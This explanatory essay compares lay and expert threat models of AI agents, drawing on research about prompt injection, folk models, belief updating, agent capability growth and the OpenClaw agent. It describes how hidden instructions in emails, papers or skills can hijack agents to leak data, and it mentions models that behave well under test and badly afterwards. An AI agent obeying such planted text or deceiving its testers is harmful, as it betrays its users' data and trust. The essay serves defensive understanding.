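# How ordinary users judge the risks of AI agents, and why their judgments lag behind what agents can do

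## What a threat model of an AI agent contains, for experts and for everyone else

An AI agent is an AI system that uses external tools to perform goal-directed tasks for a user. The term has no settled definition, but this one is workable. It comes from *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a June 2026 brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers. An agent can send email, run code or buy goods, whereas a plain chatbot only answers questions. In nearly every current agent, a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, chooses each next step. Coding agents edit a programmer's files, browsing agents click through websites, and personal assistants handle mail and calendars.

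Anyone who turns on an AI agent has some idea of what could go wrong. That idea may come from a mistake they saw a chatbot make, the messages the agent displays, or a colleague's story. Security engineers also have such ideas, but they write them down and debate them. Because users decide what an agent is allowed to access, it matters whether users' ideas lag behind what agents can now do and how far they differ from the engineers'.

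### Capability and authority

In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (2026), the security engineer Eric Rescorla explains to non-specialists how an agent uses tools. When the user types a request, a program wrapped around the model sends it to the model with a list of the available tools and a description of each. If the job needs a tool, the model replies with a structured message that names it. The wrapper runs the tool and returns the result to the model without notifying the user, and the cycle repeats until the model has an answer. Asked to set up a meeting with Alice and Bob, an agent would call one tool to find out when both are free and another to create the invitation, then report that the meeting is in the calendar. Adding a tool doesn't require retraining the model, because each tool comes with its own description.

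This design separates an agent's capability, which is what it can do when it tries, from its authority, which is the accounts, files, money and settings it has permission and the technical means to reach. Everyday talk about "powerful" AI conflates the two. A mediocre agent can do a lot of damage if it has the password to a bank account, while a brilliant agent with no connected accounts can draft a ruinous email but can't send it.

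Capability and authority also change at different times. Capability rises when the provider switches to a better model, which the user may not notice. Authority grows when the user connects another account or ticks a box marked "always allow", and it remains until someone revokes it. Rescorla points out that agents need passwords, credit cards or files to be of much use, so the user is in effect letting someone else's system act as them.

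### What goes into a threat model

A threat model is an account, explicit or not, of what could be harmed, by whom or what, by which route, and how badly. In computer security, the term has traditionally meant only a description of the attackers, their abilities and their aims. The wider definition suits agents better because an agent can do harm without an attacker.

A homeowner with a strong lock on the front door has a threat model in which a burglar comes through the door and steals the television, and the loss is the price of a new one. Much of the model's practical effect comes from what it leaves out, because a homeowner who thinks burglars only use doors will see no reason to buy window locks.

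The expert threat model of an agent starts with three sources of harm. The most obvious is the agent's own error. An agent may misread a request, fill a gap with an invented fact, or follow a badly phrased instruction to the letter. Ordinary software is largely predictable because programmers write the rules it follows, but nobody, including the designers, can reliably predict what a language model will do with a new input, and the same prompt can produce different results. Good behaviour in testing is therefore weaker evidence of reliability for an agent than for a spreadsheet. In a long task, errors can also compound from one step to the next.

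An outsider can also hijack the agent through prompt injection, which means planting instructions in a web page, email or file that the agent reads and may obey as if they came from its user. This works because the model receives the user's instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text. Delimiters mark off the parts, but they don't stop the model from treating a sentence in the material as an order. Rescorla gives the example of a reviewer who asks a model to rate a paper from 1 to 10, when the paper contains a line telling the model always to give a 10. An author can hide such a line from human readers with an invisible font. In 2025 a researcher found hidden prompts of this kind in 18 papers on a preprint site, though it is unclear whether they had any effect. With a chatbot the damage would be limited to an inflated rating, but an attacker can use a planted line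 to make an agent use a tool, for example one that reads the user's calendar and sends the contents elsewhere. Rescorla concludes that nobody knows how to defend robustly against prompt injection, and that doing so may not be feasible with current model designs.

The remaining source of harm is an agent that pursues something its user did not want, and it may do so competently. Experts define this category differently. Rescorla means a malicious model or model provider, including a model built to behave well under test and badly afterwards. The Frontier Model Forum uses "misaligned agent actions" much more broadly, for any consequential step outside the agent's intended scope, whether planted text, poor instructions or accumulated errors caused it.

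All of these may look alike to the person whose email went to the wrong address, but they have different remedies. Clearer instructions help against misunderstanding but not against text hidden by a stranger.

A longer catalogue comes from OWASP, a non-profit organisation known for its lists of common software weaknesses. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, announced ten entries:

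- goal hijack
- tool misuse
- identity and privilege abuse
- supply chain vulnerabilities
- unexpected code execution
- memory and context poisoning
- insecure communication between agents
- cascading failures
- human-agent trust exploitation
- rogue agents

Most of these entries include a reported incident. The entry on goal hijack, for example, cites EchoLeak, in which hidden prompts made an office assistant leak data. The incidents show that such attacks are possible, but not how often they happen. The entry on trust exploitation differs from the others because the weak point is a human operator, whom confident, polished explanations lead to approve a harmful action.

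### Which access makes harm possible, and what stays behind

Engineers can use a simple test to judge which agents to worry about for data theft. The danger rises sharply when one agent has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. The programmer Simon Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta," and the Frontier Model Forum recommends the test as a framework. An attacker can put instructions in the untrusted content telling the agent to send the private data out. This kind of theft fails if any one of the three is missing, which is why one proposed rule forbids an agent to have all three at once.

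The outside channel is easy to overlook. An agent that is not allowed to send email may still be able to open web links, and an attacker can have it visit a web address that contains the stolen data. Some developers now stop their agents from automatically fetching addresses that are not already in public indexes.

The test misses some risks, since an agent with no outside channel can still delete every file it can edit. Containment also doesn't help much when the attacker only wants a false answer. Rescorla notes that restricting what a compromised model can do will not stop it from writing the glowing review that the attacker requested in the planted text.

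Some of the harm can also outlast the task. Many agents keep a memory from one session to the next, and an attacker can plant a false statement in it, which security experts call memory poisoning. The agent may keep acting on that statement without further action by the attacker, even after the email or web page it came from is gone, so the damage can come weeks after the attack.

Rescorla concludes from this that engineers should assume the model is maximally malicious and limit the damage it can do by limiting its access. This is a design rule, not a prediction that the model will act against its owner. It covers all three sources of harm at once, because the engineer only has to work out what the agent could reach, not whether it is well-meaning or clever.

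### Folk models, from viruses to chatbots

Most people judge technology by folk models instead, and did so before there were agents. A folk model is a simplified explanation of a technology that non-experts hold and act on, whether or not it is correct. The classic study in computer security, *Folk Models of Home Computer Security* (Wash, 2010), used interviews to investigate why home computer users ignore so much expert advice. It found eight folk models, four of viruses and four of hackers, which the interviewees used to decide which advice to follow.

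Some people thought of viruses as vaguely "bad" things. This view doesn't explain how viruses cause damage, so it gives little reason to choose one precaution over another. Others thought of viruses as buggy software that harms only those who install it, which implies that a person who is choosy about downloads can do without an antivirus program. A third group thought of viruses as mischief that shows up as crashes and missing files. On that view, a computer that runs smoothly has no virus, and scanning it is a waste of time. A fourth group thought criminals used viruses to steal information quietly. That view gives no reason to make backups, because the thief copies files without removing them.

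The models of hackers worked the same way. If hackers are digital graffiti artists, young people showing off, there seems little reason to guard one's financial records. If they are burglars looking for bank details, a computer without any needs little protection. Others thought hackers were criminals who pursue major targets, or contractors whom criminals hire to raid large databases, and either belief implies that ordinary households are not targets.

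These people chose precautions that fitted their models, but the models left out botnets, which are large groups of hijacked home computers that an attacker uses against third parties. A computer with nothing worth stealing is still useful in a botnet, and the attacker has no reason to disturb the owner's files. Wash argues that botnets are hard to eliminate partly because they exploit these gaps in people's models.

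Folk models vary from person to person. *Too Much Knowledge?*, a later survey by Wash and Rader of a large representative sample of American internet users, found that security beliefs differed between demographic groups. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (2026) describes folk theories, a near-synonym for folk models, as informal and often incomplete but still useful for prediction. It also notes that research on folk theories is usually more interested in what people believe than in whether they are right. This leaves a gap in the evidence, because detecting a lag requires comparing people's beliefs with the system itself.

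*Into the black box* (Li, Kim and Lou, 2026) found through focus groups that laypeople built their new models of chatbots by interpreting terms such as "machine learning", by using chatbots and reasoning from what happened, and by comparing them with familiar objects. These models then shaped how people used the chatbots.

People often think of an AI assistant as a kind of search engine. In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) watched 20 participants use Copilot, the AI assistant built into Microsoft's Edge browser, to look up a cooking ingredient and plan a day out. Most thought it ran a web search and summarised the results. This was surprisingly accurate, since Copilot does base its answers on a Bing search, but it also shaped which risks they noticed. Participants watched for undisclosed advertising, a habit they had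 learned from search results and social media. They were largely unconcerned about their data. They mainly disliked the idea of its being used for advertising, and the only other risk they named was a data breach, which could happen to any online service. One participant realised only during the interview that asking for halal restaurants would let Copilot infer her religion.

A person can be roughly right about how a system works and still apply the wrong threat model to it. The study was small, with participants recruited at one London university and an average age of 25. They used Copilot to look things up, not to act in their accounts. Thinking of Copilot as a search engine works fairly well for that job. The comparison would work much worse for a system that can send messages, because people have never had to worry about a search engine sending messages on their behalf.

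*Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), a systematic review of 88 studies, found the concept fragmented and the methods diverse. Interviews and prediction tests, for example, may not measure the same kind of thing, so findings from across this research can't simply be combined.

### One inbox, two models

Take an assistant that can read its user's inbox and send mail. Each morning it summarises what has arrived and answers the routine messages.

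Judging by the worries that Seymour and colleagues heard, and by people's ordinary experience of chatbot mistakes, a typical user would think of a clumsy reply to the boss, a wrong date, a missed message, the provider scanning the mail for advertising, and perhaps a breach at the provider. All of these could happen. As a precaution, the user would naturally read the drafts for a week or two, then stop if they were good.

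A security engineer would begin with the fact that anyone who knows the user's email address can send text that the assistant will read. Suppose a stranger sends a newsletter and adds instructions, in white type on a white background, to collect messages about money and passwords and forward them to another address. When the user asks for the morning summary, the assistant fetches the new mail, and the hidden text enters the same stream as the user's request. If the model treats that text as instructions, it forwards the messages and then writes a good summary, even though the user hasn't opened or clicked on anything. Two weeks of excellent drafts were no evidence that the assistant would resist this attack, because nobody had attacked it during that time.

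A person who gives an agent access to their inbox may also be giving it a way into their other accounts, because many services send password-reset links by email.

| | A typical user's list | A security engineer's list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What could come to harm | Reputation, appointments, privacy | The whole mailbox, and accounts that reset by email |
| From whom or what | The assistant's mistakes; the company behind it | The same, plus any stranger who can send an email |
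| By which route | A bad reply; advertising; a data breach | Hidden text in an incoming message, then a message or web request going out |
| How badly | An apology or a correction | Leaked mail stays leaked; a planted instruction may stay in memory |
| Precaution | Check the drafts | Limit senders, readable folders and recipients |

The engineer's precautions each limit one part of the lethal trifecta. The Frontier Model Forum suggests letting the agent process mail only from trusted senders, narrowing its access to the inbox, or allowing it to send mail only to approved recipients. Each precaution makes the agent less useful. A salesperson, for example, would get little use from an assistant that ignores mail from strangers.

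The stakes also depend on who makes the decision. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) contrasts an AI adviser, which tells a person whether a message is safe, with an agent that handles the message itself. A person who gets bad advice because the adviser missed an attack may still decide not to follow it, but an attack that the agent misses has already succeeded. Someone who moves from the adviser to the agent may see the same chat window and friendly tone, and assume the stakes are the same too.

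### Two ways of lagging behind

Perception lag is the gap between what users believe an AI agent can do or access and what it can currently do or access.

A lag in judging capability is an outdated belief about what AI can do. For example, someone sees a chatbot fail at a task, concludes that AI can't do it, and doesn't check again. Regular use of newer systems can correct this belief, because the user can see when they succeed.

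A lag in judging an agent's authority is harder to correct. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, give the example of a programmer who believes that a coding agent cannot read the files listed in .gitignore. That list tells Git, a program for tracking and sharing code, which files to leave out. Programmers often list files containing passwords there, but this doesn't necessarily stop an agent from reading them. The programmer may judge accurately how well the agent writes code and still send secrets to an outside company. Further use won't necessarily reveal the mistake, because good work from the agent doesn't show which other files it could have opened.

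Both lags can lead people to trust an agent too little as well as too much. Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable a system is at the task at hand. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) cites a finding by Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro about nonsensical chatbot output. Users with a background in computer science or long experience of language models treated the nonsense as an error and carried on. Novices thought the model had acted autonomously, found it uncanny and became afraid of AI in general. A frightened novice may reject an assistant that would have worked well enough with narrow permissions. Novices also fear the wrong thing if they worry about the machine's supposed will and overlook the risk from a stranger's email.

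The experts also don't share one fixed standard for measuring laypeople's judgments. Rescorla would assume the worst of the model and rely on hard limits. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members build these systems, also values hard limits but doubts that they can balance security and usefulness on their own, so it would add classifiers that catch attacks some of the time. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, argues that agents that each follow their rules can still produce harm by interacting, and that a framework that certifies them one at a time would pass the whole system as secure. On that view, the engineer's column in the table is also incomplete, because it considers only one assistant and one inbox.

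These experts disagree about which defences work and how much a threat model should cover, but none of them disputes that what an agent can access determines much of the damage it can do. A user who is wrong about which accounts an agent can open is therefore mistaken under any of the expert models, whereas some experts would share a user's mistake about whether an agent will ever turn rogue.

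## Judging an agent by the mistakes it used to make

Few people see a systematic test of the agent they use. They watch it do a few tasks, or remember how an earlier chatbot did, and guess the rest. *Behavior Latticing* (2026) reports an example from an evaluation of an AI assistant called DAWN. All the participants were already frequent users of language models. One said she would find the agent's proposed actions helpful, but her earlier experience with AI made her doubt that it could carry them out. Her doubt may have been justified, but it was based on what other systems had done.

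### What people infer from one wrong answer

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured this kind of guessing. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The survey didn't name the model, so participants couldn't rely on a brand's reputation. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgments on questions from 79 tasks, including mathematics, law, literature and puzzles that are hard for language models.

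Most randomly chosen pairs of questions produced no change in belief. To find pairs that did, the researchers trained a small language model to predict when a person would revise an estimate. It predicted an average chance of revision of 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. In one example, a correct answer to a basic question about colour did little to change beliefs about a complex chemistry question, but a wrong answer was more likely to change them. These percentages don't measure how much people revised their estimates.

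Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, offer an explanation they call human projection, in which people assume that what is hard for a person is also hard for an AI. Their reasoning starts from how a teacher might judge a pupil. The pupil's chance of solving a problem rises with ability and falls with the problem's difficulty, so failing an easy problem is stronger evidence of low ability than failing a hard one.

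Failing an easy problem can be much stronger evidence that a pupil is weak than failing a hard one. Suppose a strong pupil fails 2% of easy problems and 50% of hard ones, a weak pupil fails 30% and 80%, and a new pupil is equally likely to be either. If the new pupil fails a hard problem, the chance that they are strong drops from 50% to about 38%. If they fail an easy one instead, it drops to about 6%.

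This reasoning can mislead when the "pupil" is an AI, because its failures may not follow human difficulty. Dreyfuss and Raux express the difficulty that a user perceives as a weighted average:

perceived difficulty = λ × difficulty for humans + (1 − λ) × difficulty for the AI

Here λ runs from 0, for a user who doesn't project at all, to 1, for a user who goes entirely by human difficulty.

One study tested whether people expect AI to struggle with the same problems that humans do. It used 414 multiple-choice mathematics problems from an international school test and measured each problem's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT solved 82% of the problems, compared with 67% for the average adult, and its failures were spread almost evenly across easy and hard ones. The 911 participants who predicted its performance nevertheless expected it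 to do worse on problems that people find hard. The decline they expected was about half as steep as the one that 222 other participants predicted for a human test-taker. Participants predicting ChatGPT's performance also lowered their estimates more after it failed an easy problem than after a hard one.

A field experiment found that such inferences can put people off a useful system. Dewey, a chatbot on a website for parents, sometimes misunderstands a question and answers a different one. A parent who asks which brand of car seat to buy might get advice on where in the car to install it, or a discussion of baby food brands. Both answers are useless, but a person is more likely to make the first mistake. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents three good answers followed by two useless ones. About half saw mistakes a person might make, and the rest saw stranger ones.

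The strange mistakes lowered parents' estimates of the chatbot's accuracy by 80% more than the understandable ones did. Afterwards, 39% of the parents who had seen strange mistakes chose a link to the chatbot over a link to a list of articles, compared with 49% of those who had seen understandable ones. Over the next three weeks, 1.3% of the first group used the chatbot, compared with 3.3% of the second. Those are only about six and fifteen people, so the choice of link is the more reliable result. The chatbot's answers were mostly very useful, but these parents judged it by how odd its errors looked.

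### Too much confidence from the same evidence

Projection can also lead people to trust an AI too much. In another experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, 117 participants made 60 choices between giving a mathematics problem to a human and giving it to an AI, and learned after each choice whether it had succeeded. Humans did better than the AI on the easy problems (78% correct against 66%) but worse on the hard ones (23% against 66%), so the best policy was to give the easy problems to humans and the hard ones to the AI. At the end, 34% of participants who had worked with an AI that had a name and a human manner gave it every problem, compared with 15% when the experimenters had presented the same AI as a "black box".

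These participants had plenty of feedback and still drew an all-or-nothing conclusion. Seymour and colleagues note that people in earlier research also tended to decide that a language model either can or can't do something. Both conclusions are wrong for an agent that writes excellent reports but misreads calendars.

Vafa and colleagues found that users' overconfidence can even make a better model do worse in use. For example, one model might be able to do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who sees the second model solve a multivariable problem will naturally trust it with single-variable ones too, and get wrong answers. A user of the first model will ask it only for arithmetic, which it can do correctly.

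To see whether this happens with real models, the researchers compared eight of them with the beliefs that people would form after seeing one answer. They scored a belief b, the estimated chance of a correct answer, as follows:

- b if the model's answer was right
- α × (1 − b) if the model's answer was wrong

A larger α puts more weight on mistakes. A user with a given α relies on the model only when b is at least α/(1 + α), which is 50% for α = 1 and 99% for α = 99. With scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, GPT-4 scored highest of the eight models at the 50% threshold (0.569) and lowest at the 99% threshold (0.379). The differences at 99% were small (the best model scored 0.392), and the beliefs came from the trained predictor, not from people who had used each model. The result still counts against the idea that people always underrate new systems, since a user who saw GPT-4 get one answer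 right could easily expect too much of it.

According to *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), there is abundant evidence that people overestimate AI in professional settings. The paper cites one study in which unreliable AI advice made people three times less accurate and twice as confident. It also cites 2019 research, with more than 56,000 participants in two online field studies, in which consumers discounted algorithmic advice on tasks they saw as subjective, even though algorithms often did better. Whether people trust AI too much or too little seems to depend on the task and on what they have just seen.

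### How slowly beliefs recover

In 2015, before chatbots became common, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey described in *Algorithm Aversion* how people wrongly avoid algorithms after seeing them err. A few visible mistakes can lower trust more than the evidence warrants, so people rely less even on an algorithm that is better than the alternative. In 2020 Dietvorst and Bharti attributed the rejection of algorithms in uncertain fields to diminishing sensitivity to error, meaning that people care more about the difference between a perfect forecast and a slightly wrong one than between a bad forecast and a worse one. Other researchers have found the opposite tendency, "algorithm appreciation". Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that projection could help explain both.

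People react strongly to an AI's errors, but *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) found that they change their minds about it slowly. In the experiment, 240 American adults used a simulated AI for three tasks in random order, with ten rounds of each. They weren't told that the AI was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about pictures. In each round, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer and the AI's answer, and estimated the AI's chance of being right next time.

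The researchers compared these estimates with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. If someone starts with the estimate p and then sees c correct answers and f failures, the new estimate should be:

(S × p + c) / (S + c + f)

The number S measures how firmly the person held the first estimate, as if it rested on S earlier observations. The researchers inferred it by asking participants what they would believe after one correct or one incorrect answer. For a person with p = 60% and S = 10 who sees one failure, the formula gives 6/11, or about 55%. On average, participants moved in the right direction but only about half as far as the formula predicts, which in this example would leave the estimate at about 57%.

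Beliefs also carried over from one task to the next. A person whose estimate was 10 points higher at the end of one task began the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. The researchers treated a complete reset as the rational benchmark, which is a strict standard because a system's performance on one task may be some evidence about its performance on another. In this experiment, though, the carryover was a poor guide because the AI's accuracy ranged from 30% to 90%. Participants who expected the AI to be right were also much more likely to let it answer.

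The average hides a lot of variation. In *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju reanalysed the same 7,200 rounds and found that 67.3% of the reported beliefs didn't change at all after feedback. Those that did change moved by 0.95 of the full Bayesian step. People were more likely to change their report when the outcome differed more from what they expected. Participants who never changed their reports had seen feedback that was just as surprising on average, but their final estimates missed the AI's real accuracy by an average of 30 points, compared with 21 for everyone else.

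An unchanged report may mean that the person learned nothing, or only that they didn't bother to move a slider by two points. The 0.95 figure also covers only the cases in which people changed their reports, so it doesn't show that their underlying beliefs follow Bayes' rule. If the pattern does reflect real beliefs, an outdated opinion of an agent could persist through many small improvements and then change abruptly after a surprise.

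Slow updating and algorithm aversion are compatible, because participants in the Biswas experiment saw how the AI had done even when they answered a question themselves, whereas someone who stops using an agent after a bad week no longer sees how it performs. People who keep using AI do seem to revise their views. In *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (2025), participants in every field covered described growing more positive about AI tools with more exposure, especially where their organisation supported the tools. Their views didn't necessarily become more accurate, however, and some participants held mistaken beliefs about what the tools could do.

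The Biswas experiment also kept the AI's accuracy fixed within each task, so it doesn't show how people's judgments change as a system improves. Dreyfuss and Raux modeled that case mathematically. In their model, projection first delays the adoption of an improving AI. Once people adopt it, they use it too widely, even for tasks that humans do better. Their experiments didn't follow users over time, so they didn't test this prediction about perception lag.

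### What a year can do to an old opinion

Agents have improved quickly enough for users' slow learning to matter. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) gave agents real paid freelance projects and measured how often their work was at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, more than sixteen times the best result thirteen months earlier.

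Someone who concluded in October 2025 that agents couldn't do freelance work was close to the truth. In November 2026 the best agent still failed more often than not, but it succeeded on about two projects in five, which someone who still held that view would have missed. Anthropic's table also gives a success rate of about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Two people who tried different agents in the same week could therefore have formed very different but accurate impressions of "AI".

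Some abilities improve where ordinary users won't see them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, builds simulated company networks to measure how well models can break into computer systems. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026), it reported that both models had compromised its hardest network in every completed run without human help. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. No model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended network until April 2026.

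The institute ran these tests with the models' safeguards off and nobody defending the network, and a setup error gave the models some extra starting access. The results don't show that a consumer's assistant would attack anything. But a person who has only used an agent to sort receipts has seen nothing to suggest that a closely related model can break into a company's network.

Three reasonable ways of learning about an agent can fall behind its progress, as an invented example shows. Suppose successive versions of an agent have true success rates of 10%, 20%, 40% and 80%, and each trial is long enough to reveal the rate exactly. One user averages everything they have seen. Another gives equal weight to the newest trial and their previous estimate, so their estimate goes from 10% to 15%, 27.5% and then 53.75%. A third gives up after the first trial. The last column shows their estimates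 if the agent then stays at 80% for two more trials.

| Way of learning | Estimate after four trials | Gap from the true 80% | Estimate after two more trials at 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain average | 37.5% | 42.5 points | 51.7% |
| Half the weight on the newest trial | 53.75% | 26.25 points | 73.4% |
| Quit after the first trial | 10% | 70 points | 10% |

All of these users read their evidence correctly. The first two fall behind because they give weight to versions that no longer exist, and they would catch up if progress stopped. The user who quit can't catch up without another source of information. Real users learn from a few individual successes and failures, so their estimates would be noisier.

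If the success rates come in the reverse order, the lag produces overconfidence. A person who starts an agent on easy work and moves on to harder jobs might see success rates of 80%, 40%, 20% and 10%. The plain average is again 37.5%, which is now far too high, and the user who favours recent trials expects 25%. Whether a particular user will expect too little of an improving agent therefore also depends on how quickly they give it harder work.

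*Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (Shome, Krishnan and Das, 2025) cites earlier research in which updates that improved AI models sometimes made people less successful, because the updates disrupted their understanding of the system. A person who has learned which of an agent's tasks to check may keep checking the same ones after an update, even if the mistakes are now in others.

### The failures that users talk about

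When people describe the risks of AI in their own words, they often mention poor performance. Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy AI*, studied 4,438 Reddit posts and 48,797 comments about seven chatbots, from November 2022 to June 2025. They used a language model to sort the reported risks into seven categories taken from a US government framework. The model's category matched the researchers' in 87% of a sample of 200. The most common category was "valid and reliable", which covers failures to work correctly, such as inventing facts. Other worries varied by product. For example, discussions of Gemini more often involved privacy, and those of Claude more often involved security.

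These complaints were about chatbots, not agents, and people only complain about problems they notice. A reader who knows the subject may spot an invented fact, but a user may see no sign that an agent has sent a message to a stranger. The count therefore shows which problems people encounter and discuss, but not which risks do the most damage.

Shome and colleagues watched 31 people use two commercial agents, OpenAI's Operator and Manus, for simple tasks of the kind companies advertise. Most succeeded and were impressed, but they ran into recurring problems. The agents' abilities didn't match what people expected, and the agents acted as if they had users' trust before earning it. They were also poor at recognising their own limits, which makes them a poor source of correction for users who don't know those limits either.

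Bad experiences can also shape how safe users think agents are, although the evidence for this is thin. For *PrivWeb*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 Chinese users of agents that operate websites and other software. One had seen similar software fail to protect privacy, and tended to see these agents as particularly risky. That experience involved a privacy failure rather than an agent's failure to finish a task. Participants also distrusted agents because of news events, other people's stories and the company's reputation.

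One of the 15 participants imagined an attacker who takes control of the browser, opens the user's email account and sends its contents elsewhere. That is close to a security engineer's threat model of an inbox assistant. But 14 were men, 11 had a master's degree or a doctorate, and some had built agents themselves, so they were not typical users. Even in this group, many had no clear idea what data the agents collected or shared.

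### When incompetence limits the damage

Judging an agent's risk by its failures can mislead users, because a more capable agent isn't always safer. Greater skill usually reduces the agent's own mistakes, but a hijacking succeeds only if the agent follows the attacker's instructions and is competent enough to carry them out. An agent that can't navigate a website may therefore be of little use to a thief.

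In *RiOSWorld*, Yang, Shao and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents intended to take risky actions and whether they carried them out. They ran agents built on ten models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on 492 risky tasks in a simulated computer. In 254 of the tasks, the danger came from the surroundings, such as a phishing email or a pop-up. In the other 238, it came from the user's request. A language model judged intent from each agent's reasoning and actions, and fixed rules checked whether the risky action had happened.

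Across all tasks, the agents intended the risky step 84.93% of the time and completed it 59.64% of the time. These totals imply that somewhere between 30% and 48% of the runs with a risky intention ended without the harm. (The paper's text puts this share at 64.59%, which is inconsistent with its own totals.) The size of the gap depended heavily on the kind of trap:

| Kind of risk | Intended the risky step | Completed it |
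| --- | --- | --- |
| Fake account login | 84.9% | 20.5% |
| Harmful social media post | 87.7% | 21.5% |
| Phishing email | 95.8% | 41.0% |
| Phishing website | 99.2% | 83.7% |
| Misleading text on the screen | 89.8% | 88.9% |

With fake logins, then, the agents were ready to make the mistake but usually failed to complete it. With misleading text on the screen, they almost always completed it. Incompetence also caused some of the harm. Agents often tried to close a pop-up by clicking its "X" but missed and clicked the pop-up itself, so a more precise agent would have been safer in that case.

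The exact rates apply only to this test, because Yang and colleagues stopped each run after 15 steps and made some traps easier to trigger to suit the weak agents of the time. The results still show why an agent's failure to finish tasks can give false comfort. If an agent avoided causing harm because it couldn't finish what it had begun, a more capable successor with the same judgment would cause harm more often.

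A successor may also have better judgment, however, and be harder to hijack. The chance of harm from an attack is the chance that it hijacks the agent multiplied by the chance that the hijacked agent can finish the attacker's job. The figures here are invented:

| Agent | Hijacked | Able to finish | Attacks that succeed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Older agent | 20% | 10% | 2% |
| Newer agent, much harder to hijack | 2% | 80% | 1.6% |
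| Newer agent, somewhat harder to hijack | 5% | 80% | 4% |

Both newer agents are eight times as capable as the older one and harder to hijack, but one is safer than the older agent and the other is twice as dangerous. A newer agent is more dangerous than the older one if its hijacking rate is above 2.5%, because its greater capability then outweighs its greater resistance to hijacking.

The danger to a user also depends on how often the agent faces an attack and on what it can reach. Suppose the user of the safer new agent likes its work and gives it so many more jobs that it faces three times as many attacks. For every 100 attacks the older agent would have faced, the new one faces 300, and 4.8 succeed instead of 2. If the user has also connected a bank account, each successful attack can cost more. As with the inbox assistant, the user can't tell from good everyday work whether the hijacking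 rate is 2% or 5%.

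## What early adopters of OpenClaw thought they had installed

In early 2026, many people gave an AI agent called OpenClaw broad access to their computers within weeks of first hearing about it. OpenClaw is open source, so anyone can read, copy and change its code. It runs on the user's own machine and takes instructions through a chat app such as WhatsApp or Telegram. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published it in November 2025, and it went through several names, including Clawdbot and Moltbot, before becoming OpenClaw at the end of January 2026. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August it had more than 370,000 stars on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A star is a kind of bookmark, so this number shows interest rather than installations.

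In the chat app, OpenClaw looks like one more contact. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) describes what happens to a message sent to it. OpenClaw's connector for that app checks the sender against a list of permitted people, then passes the message to a central program, the gateway, which routes it to the agent. The agent adds earlier conversation, stored memories and files of instructions, and sends everything to a language model. If the model replies with a command, the gateway hands it to a part of OpenClaw that runs with high privileges on the user's machine. That part can run the command in a sandbox, which limits what the command can access. Outside the sandbox, the command has full access to the computer's files and programs.

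A skill is an add-on, often written by a third party, that gives the agent new instructions, code or tools. Its core is a text file that explains how to do a task, such as managing a particular calendar service. OpenClaw gives the model this text at the start of a session and treats it as trusted. Because the model can turn written instructions into commands, a skill with no code can still act like a program. Users can download skills from a public registry called ClawHub.

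OpenClaw soon spread beyond programmers. In *What Did It Actually Do?*, Peng and Li (2026) collected documentation, news, tutorials and security reports about OpenClaw, and found installation events, ready-made cloud versions, and people who charged to install or remove it. In March 2026 the Chinese company Tencent connected OpenClaw to WeChat. One of OpenClaw's own maintainers had already warned that it was far too dangerous for anyone who couldn't use a command line.

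### Sixteen interviews

Peng and Li also interviewed 16 people aged 20 to 38, recruited through university mailing lists, social media, online AI communities and personal contacts. Some had little technical knowledge, some regularly configured AI tools, and some had deployed or inspected agents professionally. Several had used OpenClaw or something similar, while others knew it only from tutorials, news or friends, so the interviews cover people close to adopting an agent as well as people who already had.

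The interviewers asked how participants had come across such agents, what they thought the agents could do, and how they decided what to trust. The interviewers then took participants through two scenarios. In one, the user installs a skill written by a stranger. In the other, the user asks the agent to get a programming project running, and the agent may install more software, change settings and leave things behind. Finally, participants looked at rough designs for screens that would show what an agent had done.

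Fourteen of the 16 participants had started using these agents because of urgency, pressure or social influence, without first considering security. One had started because they felt left behind. A few were simply curious. Some participants with less technical knowledge said they would ask a friend to install the agent, and one described this as their main protection. A knowledgeable friend can avoid setup mistakes but can't control which emails the agent reads or which skills the user adds later.

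Twelve participants recognised that skills could be risky but had no concrete idea of what a skill can do. One didn't know whether to imagine an extension, a script or "just a smarter prompt", and thought these carried very different levels of danger. The confusion is understandable, since a skill can be any of them. But it leaves people with no basis for choosing a precaution, like the home computer users in Wash's study who thought of viruses as vaguely "bad".

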